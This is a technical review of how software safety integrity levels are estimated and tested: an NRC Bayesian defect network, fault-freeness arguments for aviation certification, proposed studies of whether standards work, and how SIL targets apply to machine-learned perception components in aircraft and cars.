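The NRC team divided development into five phases. Nobody can directly observe the quality of the development work or the checking in each phase, so someone who knows the project scores 125 activities, such as writing the requirements, analysing hazards, planning tests and controlling changes. The team took these activities mainly from a standard on software checking. An activity scores Low if the developers or checkers did less than required, Medium if they did everything required, and High if they also did extra work that should improve the software significantly.

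The two qualities determine how many defects the developers introduce and what share the checkers catch. The network measures program size in function points, which count what a program does instead of its lines of code. For a protection program of 50 function points with Medium quality throughout, the average results are:

| Phase | Defects introduced | New defects caught | Earlier defects caught | Defects left |
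|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 19.7 | 79% | – | 4.1 |
| Design | 42.6 | 79% | 46% | 11.0 |
| Implementation | 49.5 | 84% | 48% | 13.7 |
| Testing | 19.9 | 73% | 70% | 9.5 |
| Installation | 12.6 | 80% | 70% | 5.3 |

In the network, improving the development work in the requirements phase from Medium to High lowers the final number of defects by 0.04%. Improving the checking during installation lowers it by 65%, although two of the experts who supplied the network's numbers thought that installation neither added nor removed faults. Requirements work has so little effect because a requirements mistake gets four more chances to be caught, and the network treats these chances as independent. In practice, if the requirements give the wrong pressure limit, the designers, programmers and testers will probably all use it. The network's estimates are therefore most optimistic for the type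 of mistake that caused the 737 MAX crashes and many of the late faults in SHOLIS.

### Where the numbers come from

| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| Which activities count | Standards, with a review by thirteen experts |
| How well the scores reveal quality | Seven experts |
| Defects introduced per function point | The same seven experts, with adjustments from a handbook and from 42 faults in the two systems' own records |
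| Chance of catching a defect | The same seven experts, with handbook adjustments for new defects only |
| Chance that a defect causes a failure | About 4,460 demands on reactor protection systems, and the network's own estimate of defects |
| Scores for a particular system | One person for each system |

The seven experts worked in nuclear software, and only two of them answered every question. For Medium-quality requirements work, their typical figures for defects per function point were 0.012, 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 4.0, so the highest was over 300 times the lowest. In one case, three experts put the chance of catching defects from earlier phases at 75% to 85%, while two others put it at 30% and 12%. Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues reported a related problem in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1998). The network they built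 for nuclear software in the 1990s needed large tables of probabilities, and this raised difficult questions about how to obtain them.

The NRC team fitted probability distributions to the answers so that the disagreement would show up as uncertainty in the result. *Bayesian Belief Network Model Quantification Using Distribution-Based Node Probability and Experienced Data* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a journal paper from the same project, reports the effect of leaving out the two most unusual opinions on each question. For one of the two systems the team assessed, the estimate fell from 9.9 remaining defects to 7.5, and its standard deviation fell from 13.2 to 7.9. The range narrowed without any new evidence, and the excluded opinions may have been right.

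The handbook data came from Capers Jones, whose figures had also been used to compare maturity levels. The team treated CMM level 5 with Six Sigma as High quality, level 4 as Medium, and "spiral" development, which builds software in repeated cycles, as Low. It didn't know how many projects were behind each figure, so it counted each as a single observation. It also used Jones's figure for the share of defects removed over all of development as the share caught in each phase, though a process that caught 93% in each of two successive phases would catch 99.5% of the defects present at the start.

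Lee and colleagues report that the handbook and the two systems' records together lowered the estimated average defect density for implementation work by 48%. The experts' original estimates must have been fairly uncertain for so little data to change them that much.

### From defects to failures

The team then needed the chance that one remaining defect makes the system fail on demand. It collected records of reactor shutdowns from the United States, France, South Korea and plants around the world that use one digital system. Protection software had worked in all of roughly 4,460 demands, a total partly estimated from incomplete records. From this record, the team calculated an average failure probability of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ across different designs. If a single program had met all those demands, we could say with 95% confidence that its failure probability was below about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

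The team knew of one failure of protection software at an American plant. In 1994, at Turkey Point in Florida, a device that connects emergency equipment to the diesel generators failed in a test. The team left this failure out of the calculation because nobody knew how many demands such devices had met. Including it made the team's rough figure for the American record almost four times higher, at about 0.002.

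The network estimates 5.3 defects in a typical protection program, so dividing 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ by 5.3 gives about 10⁻⁴ per defect. The team multiplied this by the number of defects in a given program to get its failure probability. One specialist it consulted objected that this method treats all faults as equally likely to be triggered. In Adams's IBM data, the most frequent faults caused failures over 3,000 times as often as the rarest. The team kept the assumption for simplicity.

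This conversion also removes most of the effect of the experts' defect counts. If they had all guessed ten times as many defects, the figure per defect would have been ten times smaller, and the final answer would hardly have changed. In effect, the network compares a given program with a typical one.

### What came out

The team tried the method on a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and on a prototype Korean reactor protection system:

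| | Test reactor | Korean prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Size in function points | 41 | 56 |
| Average defects left | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Defects left, 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 23 | 0 to 36 |
| Failure probability per demand, median | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95th percentile | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |

Both averages are in the SIL 3 band. But for the test reactor, the median is better than SIL 4 requires, and the 95th percentile is only in the SIL 2 band. The average is 67 times the median because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. An engineer could choose SIL 2, SIL 3 or SIL 4 from this one result, depending on which figure they used.

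The Korean prototype's checking was probably Low in four of the five phases, and the team assumed Medium for the fifth because nobody had installed the system. Even so, its calculated average failure probability was less than twice that of a typical licensed program. The prototype's size was also uncertain because the team estimated its function points from its lines of code. The plausible range of 42 to 120 function points gives between 7 and 30 remaining defects.

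The network can also be used to estimate how much the experts thought good development reduces defects. If every quality in the 50-point program goes from Medium to High, the program has about one remaining defect instead of five, based on the average figures. On the team's assumption that failures are proportional to defects, the failure probability falls by a factor of five or six. This is the largest improvement the scoring allows, and it is less than one step between SILs.

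Program size has a much larger effect. With Medium quality throughout, the network gives about 87 remaining defects for 500 function points and 313 for 1,000. At 10⁻⁴ per defect, the 50-point program would be in the SIL 3 band, the 500-point program in SIL 2 and the 1,000-point program in SIL 1, although all three met the same development requirements. Some of the increase between 500 and 1,000 points occurs because the network moves programs into a higher complexity class at about that size, but the general pattern supports Bishop's complaint that the technique tables ignore program size.

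Failures in service could correct the general level of the network's predictions. If protection systems started to fail more often, the figure per defect would rise, and so would every prediction. But service failures couldn't correct how the network treats development quality, because the team assumed that every licensed program in the record had Medium quality throughout. Without variation in quality, the record can't show whether better development leads to fewer failures, so this part of the network still depends on the seven experts and the handbook. The team calls it "inappropriate" to use the results for regulatory decisions.

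A later method from Idaho National Laboratory has a similar weakness. *A novel approach for software reliability analysis* (2021) traces software failures to human errors during development and estimates their probability with human reliability analysis. Its result for a digital reactor trip system agreed with values in the literature. But if those values come from other models, or from records with almost no failures, the agreement is only weak evidence for the method.

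### Choosing checks by the faults they catch

In *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward propose keeping the levels but replacing the technique tables. They point out that each technique finds particular kinds of fault, and that the tables add techniques as the level rises. For checking code, IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof at SIL 4, recommends it at SIL 2 and 3, and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. The standard doesn't explain why the faults that proof would find matter less at SIL 1.

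They would start with the faults a program might contain and choose techniques that could together find all of them. They call such a group a fault spanning set and suggest three: static analysis with formal methods, tests that exercise nearly all the code, and statistical tests based on expected use. SIL 2 would need one of these sets, SIL 3 two, and SIL 4 all three.

The pressure trip shows why a second set helps. Static analysis would catch the counter that overruns its array, which tests can miss. But it might miss the line that checks transmitter A twice, because that line is valid code. An MC/DC test would expose this error.

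Hennell, who worked at the testing-tool company LDRA, and his co-authors suggest multiplying the failure probabilities for the three sets, so that three values of 10⁻² would give 10⁻⁶. This only works if the sets miss different faults, and the authors admit that they don't know how independent the sets are. All three usually check the program against the same requirements. If those requirements contain a dangerous mistake in one project out of a thousand, the chance of missing a fault can't be lower than 10⁻³, however many sets the developers use. Even with independent sets, the product would be the chance that a fault gets past every check, not the chance that the program fails.

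Hennell and colleagues concede that there is no clear relationship between their levels and any particular reliability, but their scheme is easier to test than a failure rate. Researchers could plant faults in a program and count how many each set of techniques finds, and the authors suggest doing this for MC/DC. This could show that a set is incomplete long before enough failures had occurred in service to reveal it. However, it would cover only the kinds of fault researchers think of planting, and they are likely to choose the ones the techniques were designed to find.

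### Confidence that there are no faults

Extra checking could make us more confident that software has fewer faults and so fails less often, or that it has no faults at all of the kind that could cause a failure of the severity in question. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) prefer the second interpretation in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a short paper for a workshop on testing safety standards. Under this theory, a stricter level raises the probability that the software has no such faults, but does not promise a lower failure rate.

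Let p be the probability that the program is fault-free, and q the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

A fault-free program never fails, so the first term stays the same however large n becomes. If p is 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software will never fail in the lifetime of the aircraft type, even over a billion flights. This conclusion doesn't require demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

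The second term covers the possibility that the program has a fault. Nobody knows q, so Rushby and colleagues use the value that gives the worst prediction, much as Bishop and Bloomfield do in their limit on failure rates. If p is above 0.9, this worst-case prediction stays well above p as long as the number of failure-free flights so far is more than about a tenth of the flights still to come.

If p is 0.9 and the aircraft has made 1,000 test flights, it has, in the worst case, about a 93% chance of completing the next 10,000 without a software failure. If it does, its 11,000 flights support a similar prediction for the next 110,000. At the start, certifiers therefore need enough evidence only for the first six months or so, when the fleet is small, rather than for the aircraft's whole lifetime. Each period without a failure then supports a prediction for the next. Rushby and colleagues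 call this "bootstrapping" and think it is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in aviation.

The theory explains well how regulators can accept software that nobody could test for long enough. But the passengers on the early flights carry the risk, and a possible 7% chance of a catastrophic failure in the first 10,000 flights would be far too high. The theory needs p to be very close to 1, and it needs "fault-free" to mean free of mistakes in the requirements too.

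The formula doesn't give the value of p, so Rushby and colleagues propose two ways to estimate it. The first is to ask certifiers how many out of 100 systems that have met a particular group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of the kind of mistake those objectives are meant to prevent. The second is to count how many such systems have been in use without ever having that kind of failure. They would then use Bayesian networks to combine the estimates for the separate groups of objectives into a value of p for the whole standard.

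The first method collects more expert opinion, which the second could contradict. The second method could also compare levels more easily than a study of failure rates, since researchers would only need to know whether each system has ever failed in the relevant way. With 100 systems at each level, they could usually distinguish a 10% chance of a fault from a 1% chance. The systems would need to have been in service long enough for their faults to appear, and operators would have to report failures as reliably for level D software as they do for level A.

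Rushby and colleagues also plan to show certifiers the theory, with plausible numbers filled in, and ask whether they accept it. If they do, the next step would be to find rigorous evidence for p. Certifiers already approve aircraft based on the DO-178C objectives, so they may well accept a theory that justifies what they do. Their acceptance would therefore be weak evidence about whether p is 0.9 or 0.9999.

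## What study would show whether a standard works?

Data on software built to a standard might show how reliable that software is, which certifiers' opinions can't. On 13 May 2014, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway held a workshop on how to get such data. They describe the discussion in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015).

"Planning the Unplanned Experiment" argues that when regulators and companies rely on software because it conforms to a standard, without knowing whether the standard works, they are running an experiment. Developers build the software, and people find out later whether the system is safe. If nobody decides beforehand which data to collect, the experiment is unplanned and will probably not give a clear answer.

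### Four meanings of "works"

Standards rarely contain a testable claim about their own effects. The car standard ISO 26262, for example, offers guidance to "help avoid" certain risks but doesn't specify a particular result. Graydon and Holloway sort the workshop's definitions of "works" into four groups.

Under the most ambitious definition, a standard works if following it limits uncertainty about the software's behaviour. Each requirement may catch mistakes the others miss, and certifiers judge whether dangerous faults are likely to remain, which is what a company most needs to know before it relies on a pressure trip. Graydon and Holloway think too little is known to say whether any standard works in this sense.

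It is easier to check whether a standard makes particular mistakes rarer. If several trips have failed because programmers entered a limit in the wrong unit, a committee could require a unit check, and researchers could see whether the mistake becomes less common. Lessons from old failures may not apply to new technology, though. A ban on most backward jumps may have prevented errors in assembly language, but programmers can't apply it to most modern languages.

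A standard could also work by raising the competence of developers, either because they learn good practice from it or because incompetent companies can't meet it. Several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard.

Fourth, a standard may give certifiers leverage. Assessors who can refuse a certificate can insist on a safer design, even if the standard's requirements are vague. The engineer who rejected the worst program on the C-130J had this power.

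IEC 61508's failure bands are justified only if the first definition holds numerically. If the standard only kept bad suppliers out of the market, it would make plants safer, but the company with the pressure vessel still couldn't treat software failures as negligible.

The answer may also depend on whether "works" refers to correctness or to safety. Some car radios turn up the volume as the car speeds up, so they need a data link to the engine's computer. An attacker might use that link to reach the brakes, so the radio could make the car less safe even if its software had no faults.

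### A test that standards could not fail

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, used a simpler criterion, that a standard is effective if, when used properly, it improves the quality of the software cost-effectively. They came across more than 250 software engineering standards, searched the literature and did a few studies of company standards, but found no evidence that any existing standard met the criterion.

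That doesn't mean the standards failed. Fenton and Neil were more concerned that most standards were too vague for anyone to find out whether they worked. A draft of IEC 61508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", so conformance depended on the assessor's opinion. One replacement they suggested was for an independent reviewer with five years' experience of technical editing to spend at least three hours on each module and rate its readability from 0 to 4, with a 3 needed to pass. An assessor could check objectively that this review had happened, but it would still be unclear whether readable code fails less often.

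Researchers compared software standards with the British safety standard for pushchairs. All 28 of the pushchair standard's requirements are about the pushchair itself, and 11 of those cover properties that depend on how people use it. In the British defence standard 00-55, 88 of the 115 requirements were about the development process, and none were about how the finished software performs in use.

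Fenton and Neil thought it made no scientific sense to evaluate a whole software standard at once. They proposed dividing it into "ministandards", such as one for design and one for maintenance. A ministandard would be successful if projects that followed it more closely got greater benefits, and if those benefits were worth the cost.

### Records from past projects

The most direct study would collect service records for software at each level and compare the numbers of dangerous failures. It would cover real developers, assessors and customers, over far more hours than any test before release. The records should also reflect indirect effects, such as developers working more carefully because they expect an outside auditor.

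Companies have reasons not to release these records, since competitors might copy their methods and people might use the data against them in court. Holloway and Johnson add in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that companies even keep secret how they satisfy the standards. Fusani and Lami drew on years of assessing companies for *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), but non-disclosure agreements limited them to one-line examples. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted broker could collect the data, anonymize it and pass it to researchers.

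Even complete records might not be comparable, because companies count defects differently, as they did in the maturity studies. Fusani and Lami also report that independent assessors interpret conformance in their own ways, so two SIL 3 certificates from different assessors may represent different amounts of work. This would tend to blur any real difference between levels.

A more serious problem is that careful developers would probably meet the standard and build safe products even if the standard had no effect. Good safety records in industries that use standards are therefore weak evidence that the standards caused them.

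Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing projects at different levels within one company, as Harter and colleagues did with a single contractor. But the company may give its SIL 3 work to its best engineers. Researchers could also follow companies that adopted a standard only because a regulator began to require it, since those companies did not choose it out of an existing concern for quality.

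### How many failures, and how many projects?

Suppose that researchers get the records they want for two groups of systems. One group has a true rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the limit for SIL 2, and the other has 10⁻⁷, the limit for SIL 3. To expect 10 failures in the first group and 1 in the second, they need

10 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷ hours

of operation from each group. A thousand units running day and night would take about 14 months.

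If the researchers saw 10 failures in one group and 1 in the other, they could be fairly confident that the rates differed, because equal rates would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The actual counts would vary, though, so the study would find a statistically significant difference about three times in four. Comparing the limits for SIL 3 and SIL 4 would take ten times as many hours, or 11 years with a thousand units.

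These numbers of hours are realistic. Short's estimate for railway signalling covered 71 times as many hours as one of these groups needs, although all were for SIL 4 equipment.

However, the calculation only compares particular programs. If all thousand units run the same software, they contain the same faults, and their records only show how well one team did on one project. A different team could follow the same standard and leave a fault that the first team avoided. To learn about the standard, researchers have to count each project once, however many units run its software.

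Bishop's figures for dangerous faults show how much this matters. After 10,000 hours of testing, a process that just meets SIL 1 in the worst case leaves a dangerous fault in 27% of programs, and one that just meets SIL 2 leaves one in 2.7%. Suppose that real processes match these figures, and that researchers follow one project at each level until every dangerous fault has appeared. The possible results are:

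| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both programs are the same, usually with no dangerous fault | 72% |
| Only the SIL 1 program has a fault | 26% |
| Only the SIL 2 program has a fault | 2% |

The study would therefore miss a real tenfold difference about three times in four, and observing more copies of each program or more years of operation would not help. The researchers would need about 40 projects at each level for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. To distinguish SIL 2 from SIL 3, if 2.7% and 0.27% of programs have faults, they would need more than 400 projects at each level.

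### Experiments with developers

Researchers can address the problem of careful developers with an experiment that assigns people to methods at random. Students are easy to recruit but may not work like professionals, who are hard to recruit and have little time to spare. The tasks therefore have to be small, and sceptics can object that the code was nothing like theirs. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies could let employees take part during working hours, as they already do for reviewing technical papers.

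Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, proposed an experiment that doesn't require company records. One team would verify an open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent at each level.

This would be a good way to measure what the extra checks find, because the program is the same throughout. It couldn't show whether level A developers make fewer mistakes in the first place, since nobody would be writing new software. The comparison between levels D and C would also depend on which team was better. Daniels thinks the question matters even though DO-178B seems to work well. If nobody knows why it works, people who want to cut costs might drop an activity that prevents accidents.

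### Testing one technique at a time

Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, propose an experiment on a single practice, writing requirements more formally. Case studies show that people find mistakes when they do this, as they did on SHOLIS. Habli and Rae list five possible reasons:

- The new notation is more precise.
- Rewriting requirements in any form makes people notice mistakes.
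- The people who use formal methods are experts.
- They spend more time on the requirements.
- Their software tools find the mistakes.

If the second explanation is right, a team could get the same benefit by rewriting its requirements in plain English. In an experiment, participants would rewrite a set of requirements and report the problems they found. The researchers would vary the formality, the amount of rewriting, the participants' expertise, the time allowed and the degree of automation. If increasing one factor led people to find more problems, whatever the levels of the others, that would support the explanation based on that factor.

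With only two settings for each factor, there are 32 combinations, and ten people for each would make 320 participants. Habli and Rae say they don't know how many they would need. They suggest recruiting one supporter of each explanation and having them agree on the design, so that nobody could dismiss the result as unfair.

An experiment like this can establish cause and effect, which service records rarely can. But a standard may work because of how its techniques combine, or simply because a team has a defined set of practices, and tests of separate techniques would miss those benefits. They would also count the mistakes found, which doesn't translate directly into a failure rate.

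### Judging standards by uncertainty

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accidents and would instead measure how much they reduce uncertainty. For the pressure trip, an assessor may be unsure whether the limit in the requirements is right and whether the code applies it properly. Better standards and higher integrity levels should reduce these uncertainties more.

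To test whether a standard works, reviewers would write out the argument behind each level and the reasons to doubt it. For example, one claim might be that testing shows the software meets all its safety requirements, and a reason to doubt it is that the program may still crash on an input nobody tried. Developers can answer this doubt with a code review or, better, static analysis, but the reviewers must then ask how competent the people who checked the code were or how reliable the tool is. If the same doubts remain at SIL 3 as at SIL 2, the extra requirements have achieved nothing.

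McDermid would start with expert reviews on paper, then try experiments, perhaps with students, and finally use company data. He guesses that some standards would fail, such as EN 50128, which has the same software measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

The paper review would be cheap and need no confidential data. It could expose levels that make no difference, but a pass would mean only that experts expect the higher level to be better, not that it makes dangerous failures ten times rarer.

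### Since the workshop

Nobody appears to have run Daniels's experiment, or to have published a study since 2014 that compares dangerous failures in safety software across integrity levels. Researchers have continued to test individual techniques. For example, *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared three hazard analysis methods by how many software safety requirements people identified and how long they took. Osborne's doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice* (2024), concludes that decades of attempts to fix software safety practice "seem to have been largely ineffective". It offers a way to compare what engineers do with what their processes require, but it doesn't compare results by integrity level.

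The closest study, *sec-certs* (2023), is about IT security. It matched products certified under the Common Criteria, an international security standard whose evaluation assurance levels work much like SILs, with a public database of vulnerabilities. A product's level had almost no correlation with its number of known vulnerabilities (−0.02). The correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities.

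Only 362 of 5,356 certificates had any known vulnerability, so the severity result is based on far fewer products than the other result. The comparison leaves out smart cards because their makers rarely report to the database. The database listed only two distinct flaws in smart cards, but one of them affected 16 certified cards. Counting those cards as 16 separate failures would repeat the mistake of counting copies as projects.

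The products' makers also chose the level themselves, so some of the difference in severity may come from careful companies choosing stricter levels. Still, if stricter levels affect safety software in the same way, a count of all faults together, like the one for the C-130J, would miss the benefit.

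## Do integrity levels carry over to machine learning?

Good safety software fails so rarely that researchers can hardly compare integrity levels. Trained models often fail frequently enough that developers can count the failures. For example, a neural network that detects people in camera images might miss someone in one image in fifty, and its developers can measure that before installing it. The failure bands are therefore still usable, at least as targets. The technique tables are harder to use because they are meant for code written by people.

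### What changes when the component is trained

A reviewer can compare the pressure trip's code with its written specification. But for a vehicle that must stop when a pedestrian is in its path, nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Developers instead collect labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

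In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a paper on the car safety standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out that when a network learns to recognize pedestrians, the training images take the place of the specification, although they can never be complete. Engineers can still specify parts of the task. For example, they could reject any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. Retraining, even on the same data, can produce a network with a very different internal structure, so assessors can't easily reuse an earlier assessment.

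Salay and colleagues checked which of the standard's software techniques apply to machine learning. Of the 34 techniques for individual units of code, about 40% do not apply to a trained model. One is the rule against using a variable name for two purposes. Others, such as testing at boundary values, work unchanged because the tester never looks inside the unit. The highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were mostly at the lower integrity levels, so developers lose most of these techniques at the strictest levels.

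Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues more generally that using strict techniques to reach a SIL assumes that the way people design and build a program determines what it does. The design of a learned model, however, determines only "how it learns, but not what it will learn". A team could prove its training code free of errors and still get a model that overlooks people in wheelchairs, because few appeared in the training data. Khlaaf concludes that following the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot by itself make failures improbable enough. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper, which reappeared as a preprint in June 2026.

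Khlaaf still wants developers to apply the techniques to the ordinary software around the model, where one numerical error led to uncontrolled acceleration. Khlaaf also calls the effectiveness of these methods for conventional software "well-established", but the maturity studies and the C-130J analysis don't support so strong a claim. The argument doesn't depend on it, because if the link between techniques and failure rates is uncertain for conventional software, it is even weaker for behaviour that a model learns.

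Setting the level is much less of a problem. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that risk analysts already treat a control system as a black box. A robot that carries patients needs a SIL whatever is inside it, and analysts can work out the level in the usual way. Only the rules for judging whether the robot has met that level may have to differ.

### How the standards grade AI

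The technique tables in the second edition of IEC 61508 include using AI to correct faults. According to *AI at work* (2021), the standard neither recommends nor advises against this at SIL 1, and rates it "not recommended" at the higher levels.

The main guidance since then is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of January 2024, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

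| Class | Can developers show that it is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Only by adding other methods to those standards |
| III | No suitable methods were known in 2024 |

Parts of a single product can fall into different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in class II or III.

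The report also assigns usage levels, from A1 to D, according to how the AI is used. At A1, AI inside the safety system can make decisions automatically. At B1 and B2, developers use it only as a tool while building the system, and at D it is completely separate from the safety function. None of these levels is a failure rate. For class II, the classification table calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" at every usage level from A1 to C. Engineers are to work out those requirements from existing safety concepts and a literature review, so the report provides no measurements that would link a method to a SIL.

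KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, criticised the scheme while it was still a draft. Its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* objects that the classes depend on compliance with standards and that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. Under the scheme, a network that guards a packing machine could get the same grade as one that guards a reactor.

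The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, but it was still in development in 2026. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Germany's standards body, DIN, still lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in *Artificial intelligence*.

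The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440. BSI's public-comment draft of Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software, and covers class II only in combination with TS 22440. It also allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware for a class III network, but that rating would not measure how often the network misses a pedestrian. IEC says that the related requirements in Part 1 cover only hazard and risk analysis and refer to outside guidance for the rest.

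For cars, PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 to AI and focuses more on data and tools than on code. But *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) reports that PAS 8800 does not distinguish implementation methods by integrity level, so the methods are the same for a model at ASIL D as for one at ASIL A. This may be the honest choice, since nobody seems to have evidence that one way of collecting data justifies a higher level than another.

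In aviation, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. It released its draft, ARP6983/ED-324, for comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but the document does not seem to have appeared by early December. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting papers, including one on reinforcement learning, as late as June 2027.

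In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Pai (2025) expects aviation regulators to require both a development assurance level and a failure probability for machine-learned components. DO-178C does not use failure probabilities for ordinary software, but testers can easily count the errors of a network that misses one image in ten.

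### From missed images to failures per hour

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, explains why operators don't yet use AI for tasks such as spotting obstacles on the track. The typical accuracy target for models is 80 to 99%, while SIL 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. These figures can't be compared directly, because accuracy is measured per image and SIL 4 per hour, and a system usually sees many images before it has to act.

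Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The system therefore fails if the network misses 7 or more. If it misses each image with probability m, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

P = Σ C(12, k) mᵏ (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

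where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With m = 0.1 this is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which meets Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai assumes two signs on a four-hour flight, or one every two hours, so the PFH is

5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

This is slightly too high for SIL 1, but it is acceptable here because the pilots are also looking for the sign. The third column below shows the effect of a better network. The last column keeps the same share of missed images but assumes that one miss in 20 comes from an approach on which the network misses all 12 images.

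| Images missed | Accuracy | PFH if misses are independent | PFH if one miss in 20 is part of a complete miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (misses SIL 1) | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 5% | 95% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 2% | 98% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ (SIL 4) | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 99% | 3.8 × 10⁻¹² (far below the SIL 4 band) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the misses are independent, 98% accuracy is enough for SIL 4. But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light within a few seconds, so if low sun hides it in the first image, it probably hides it in the other eleven. In the last column, a network with 98% accuracy misses one sign in a thousand completely. Its PFH is about 100,000 times higher than with independent misses, and it doesn't reach even SIL 1. Halving the image error from 10% to 5% makes failures a hundred times rarer in the third column but only half as frequent in the last. A test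 that reports accuracy per image would give the same result whether or not the misses are independent.

Pai accepts that the images are correlated and uses the formula only to set requirements, which testers must then check on realistic sequences. Pai argues that the requirements are still valid because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. But a network that fails consistently could meet the requirement for images and still miss too many signs. If it misses every image of one sign in 20 and makes no other mistakes, it misses 5% of images, which is within Pai's requirement of 10%, but it also misses 5% of signs, which is 250 times the limit.

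The limit per sign is the requirement that protects the aircraft. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. That is feasible for a warning with minor consequences. A SIL 4 function with the same number of signs per hour would need 150 million such approaches.

### A statistical framework for a car

BMW faced this problem with its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the framework that Werling and colleagues describe, engineers address ordinary bugs with the ISO 26262 techniques for the relevant ASIL. For performance limits, such as detecting an object too late, they estimate probabilities from data and simulate how these combine. The overall aim is to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would, with a safety margin.

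One of their examples, with numbers chosen for illustration, is a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. A car meets one every 50 hours on average. If the system never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision, and one collision in ten would be fatal. The engineers allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this cause, so the chance p that the system fails to react must satisfy

(1/50) × p × (1/10) ≤ 10⁻⁹, which gives p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

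Multiplying p by the rate of encounters gives 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Under ISO 26262, engineers can't choose the level from this number. They use the standard's own classification, which gives ASIL B, the second-lowest level.

Demonstrating that value of p directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving. BMW instead relies on redundancy. Camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) each have their own detection channel, and the car brakes if at least two of them signal for braking. In a simplified case, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Because these counts don't give exact rates, Werling and colleagues use a probability distribution for each sensor's miss rate, with averages of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail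 independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole system as a black box would take roughly 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and all three sensors detect them too late. The true failure probability is then about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case. Measuring how often the sensors fail together takes about as much data as testing the whole system, as Butler and Finelli found for software.

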